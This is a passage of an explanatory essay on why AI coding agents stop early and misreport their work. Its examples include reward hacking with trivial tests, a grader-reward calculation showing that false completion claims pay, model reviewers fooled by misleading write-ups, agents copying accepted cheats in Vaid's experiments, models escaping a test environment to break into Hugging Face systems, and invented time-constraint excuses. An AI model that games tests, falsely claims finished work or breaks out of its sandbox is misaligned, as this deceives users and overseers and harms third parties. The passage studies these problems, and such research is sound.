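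Imitation may still explain why a model first tries skipping a step, since people's writing contains examples of it. Training can reward only what a model sometimes does, and whether skipping steps then becomes a habit depends on the rewards.

### Rewards for seeming to finish

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without achieving what the measure stands for. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, gives an example from Google DeepMind's research in which an agent has to write its own tests and then a program that passes them. The agent learns to write one test, which checks that an empty list as input gives an empty list as output, and then a useless program that passes the test by always returning an empty list.

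Fu saw a milder version while training coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests a grader would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and stopped once those passed. Fu doesn't call this reward hacking, because the agents didn't exploit a loophole or tamper with anything. It does count under the broader definition, because the agents could score well without meeting the real requirement.

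A simple calculation shows how a grader can teach a model to make false reports. Suppose a model has to review 80 files in training. If it tries to review them all, it succeeds 90% of the time and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, it runs out of room and earns nothing. If it reviews 11 files and says so, it earns 11/80, or about 0.14. If it reviews 11 and claims 80, it earns 1, or nothing if the grader notices. The table gives the average reward.

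| What the model does | Grader never notices | Grader notices half the time | Grader notices 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to review all 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reviews 11 and admits it | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Reviews 11 and claims 80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the grader reads only the report, falsely claiming to have finished the work scores highest. If the grader catches half of the false claims, doing the work scores highest, but only because the model can usually finish it. When the model can't finish, a false claim still scores more than three times as high as an honest partial report. The honest report scores higher only when the grader catches more than 86% of false claims.

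We should therefore expect false reports mainly on jobs that are hard to finish and hard to check. In Redwood Research's account, the problems mostly occurred on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check, and the parts the models skipped tended to be the harder ones. Nolan also reports that OpenAI acknowledged false claims by its coding agent, Codex, about extremely difficult or impossible tasks. In one case, the user had asked Codex to change code that didn't exist.

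Appearances can also mislead human graders. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that graders favoured longer answers and that models learned to produce them. This explains padded reports better than skipped files, though a long, confident report can also make skipped files harder to notice. Replacing the human grader with a model doesn't solve the problem. In the Redwood researcher's experience, models reviewing other models' work sometimes believed a misleading write-up, even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed.

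The strongest evidence that rewards matter comes from experiments that change them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two training runs of OpenAI's o3-mini. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools during the run in which it learned to hack its rewards, and less deceptive during the baseline run. Both runs used the same model, so a difference in the human writing it had learned from can't explain the result.

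Fu also describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, measured a model's behavior during training aimed only at coding ability. As training went on, the model increasingly did what it expected the grader to reward, even when this went against the user's wishes. On a test where honesty conflicted with completing the task, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

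The evidence that better rewards reduce the problem is weaker. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that biased reasoning had become less common in newer models. It hypothesized that updated training environments were responsible, but successive models usually differ in other ways too, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the incidents. Tang and colleagues suggest that the incentive to overstate may persist because current rewards may favour working code and completed tasks, which are easier to measure than honest reporting.

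### Product settings, brevity and limited ability

An agent can also start taking more shortcuts without any new training. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times the agent read code before changing it fell from 6.6 to 2. It also reports that a script designed to detect early stopping, avoidance of responsibility and similar behaviour found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

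The audit may depend on the tool it criticizes. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same totals and includes a note that Claude produced the report from benvanik's own data.

In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three product changes. The table lists these changes alongside the audit.

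| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| 8 March | Laurenzo's script begins to record early stopping and similar behaviour |
| 26 March | A bug begins to delete the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| 2 April | Laurenzo publishes the audit |
| 16 April | Anthropic adds strict word limits to the model's instructions |

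The lower default effort fits the timing of the first alarms. The word limits came two weeks after the audit, so they can't explain anything in it, although Nolan links the two. The three changes also don't account for the whole complaint. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo blamed in the title updates made in February. The report benvanik posted links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display.

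Cherny also examined five sessions from a user who had kept the effort setting on high. Posting as bcherny, he reported that the model had written no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The model could decide how much to reason in each turn, and he suspected that it had sometimes reasoned too little. Five sessions are too few to establish this, but they suggest that an agent may invent a detail because it didn't reason about that step, without any plan to deceive.

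Pressure to be brief can come from instructions or from training. Anthropic tested its instructions by removing them line by line and found that the word limits, 25 words between uses of tools and usually 100 in a final response, had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. This is good evidence that brevity lowers the quality of the work, but the score didn't measure whether the agent finished it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without too much computing because computing costs money. If the training penalizes length, a model may learn to stop early even when the user would gladly pay for more.

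Models also take shortcuts partly because their abilities are limited. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before the window filled up. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as long and left fewer tasks badly incomplete. But it also tended to stop well before it reached the limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

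An agent that reports broken code as working may also have made an honest mistake. Tang and colleagues found faulty code and misreported work in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, which fits this explanation. But when the Redwood researcher asked models whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't. They evidently had the information they needed, although the question may have prompted a check they hadn't made before.

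### How to tell the causes apart

Since several causes can operate together, no single test can settle the matter, but each cause predicts that something different will change the behaviour.

| Cause | What we should see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Base models take similar shortcuts, in the places where people do |
| Reward hacking or misled graders | Shortcuts increase during training and decrease when graders check better |
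| Pressure to be brief or cheap | Shortcuts decrease when developers remove length limits and penalties |
| Limited ability | Shortcuts decrease with shorter tasks or more room for text |
| Product settings | Shortcuts change when a setting changes, with no new training |

A base model is hard to test on a long task because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Researchers can instead test one model at several points in its post-training, as in the coding run that Fu describes. The changes in that run, like those in o3-mini, suggest that rewards contribute to shortcuts. Anthropic's account shows that settings matter too.

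Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and models followed instructions to cheat. One group of people wrote instructions for someone who would report die rolls on their behalf, and the researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to several models. In a second experiment, the task was to report income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Some of the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible. People followed about 25% to 40% of these, although refusing cost them money. Models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

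A model that behaved like the typical person would have refused most of these requests. The models probably complied because they are trained to follow instructions, and people may also feel a moral reluctance that models don't. This is evidence against the conduct claim, but it concerns models obeying their users, whereas the agent with the 80 files took a shortcut by disobeying its user. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

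A more direct test would give people and agents the same 80 files, the same deadline and the impression that nobody would check the report. Researchers could then compare the number of files each opened with the number each claimed to have reviewed. They could also look at which files each skipped. People might skip more as they got tired or bored, whereas an agent trained with weak graders should skip the parts that are hardest to check, wherever they come in the pile.

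### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid tested whether agents copy shortcuts from one another, as people often do. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to give up and explain why if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

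Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that showed what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a cheat is more likely to appear in the file when the problem makes cheating easy. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats the file contained. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

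Vaid compares this with research on social norms, in which people become more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. But several of the experiments suggest that much of the effect doesn't require a group:

- Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.
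- When the file presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.
- A message from the cheating teammate recommending the approach made no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 did.
- When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, although there was no cheat to copy. None cheated when the file was empty.

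These results fit an agent that infers what counts as success from its surroundings. The instructions forbid cheating, but the system accepts it, and the agent goes by what the system accepts. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, although such reasoning can omit the real cause.

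Permission doesn't explain everything, because 68% is still most of the agents. The agents also got a working method from the file, after every honest attempt had failed. Even cheating code with no author or label raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

Something like conformity may explain part of the rest. Agents copied a teammate's cheat slightly more often than their own, and a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheats from 54 of 84 to 18. But the warning also repeated the rule and identified the faulty test, so it may have worked as a reminder rather than social pressure. People also follow others partly because others' behaviour is informative. Vaid tested no people, so the experiments can't show how closely the agents resemble them.

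Whether a model kept cheating depended heavily on the text in its context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty file. The same weights can produce a mostly honest programmer or one that nearly always cheats, much as a prompt determines which character a base model plays.

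Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. So the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

### What a model saves by stopping

When people stop early, they usually save time or effort. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Someone looking for a flat may choose the first that meets their needs, because each further viewing would take an afternoon.

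The cost of searching determines how high the standard should be. Suppose the quality of each option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and looking at another option costs c on the same scale. If the best option so far has quality x, one more look improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. Looking again is worthwhile only if that is more than c, so the best rule is to stop at the first option whose quality is at least

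standard = 1 − √(2c)

If c is 0.02, the standard is 0.8 and the search takes five looks on average. If c falls to 0.005, the standard rises to 0.9 and the search takes ten. As c approaches zero, the standard approaches perfection. Simon didn't think people make such calculations, since they rarely know enough to, but the example shows why stopping early can be sensible when each step takes effort.

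A model doesn't get tired, and there is no evidence that opening the twelfth file is more unpleasant for it than opening the first. Longer tasks use electricity that the company pays for and keep the user waiting, but these affect when a model stops only through its training or settings. Examples include a penalty on length, a low effort setting, or a training environment where the model fails if it exceeds a token limit. A model trained in that way may behave as though extra steps were penalized, even in a job where they aren't.

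Reward hacking doesn't always save effort either. Nolan describes how two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to score higher. That took far more work than giving up, so "laziness" is a poor description of it. A learned tendency to seek a high score could produce both the break-in and the 69 unopened files.

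The excuses models give sound human. The Redwood researcher found that Opus 4.5 sometimes cited time constraints to justify leaving out part of a task, although there weren't any. The model probably learned this excuse from human writing, where people often say they ran out of time. But it may have learned when to stop from its rewards in training, so its reason for stopping may differ from a person's.
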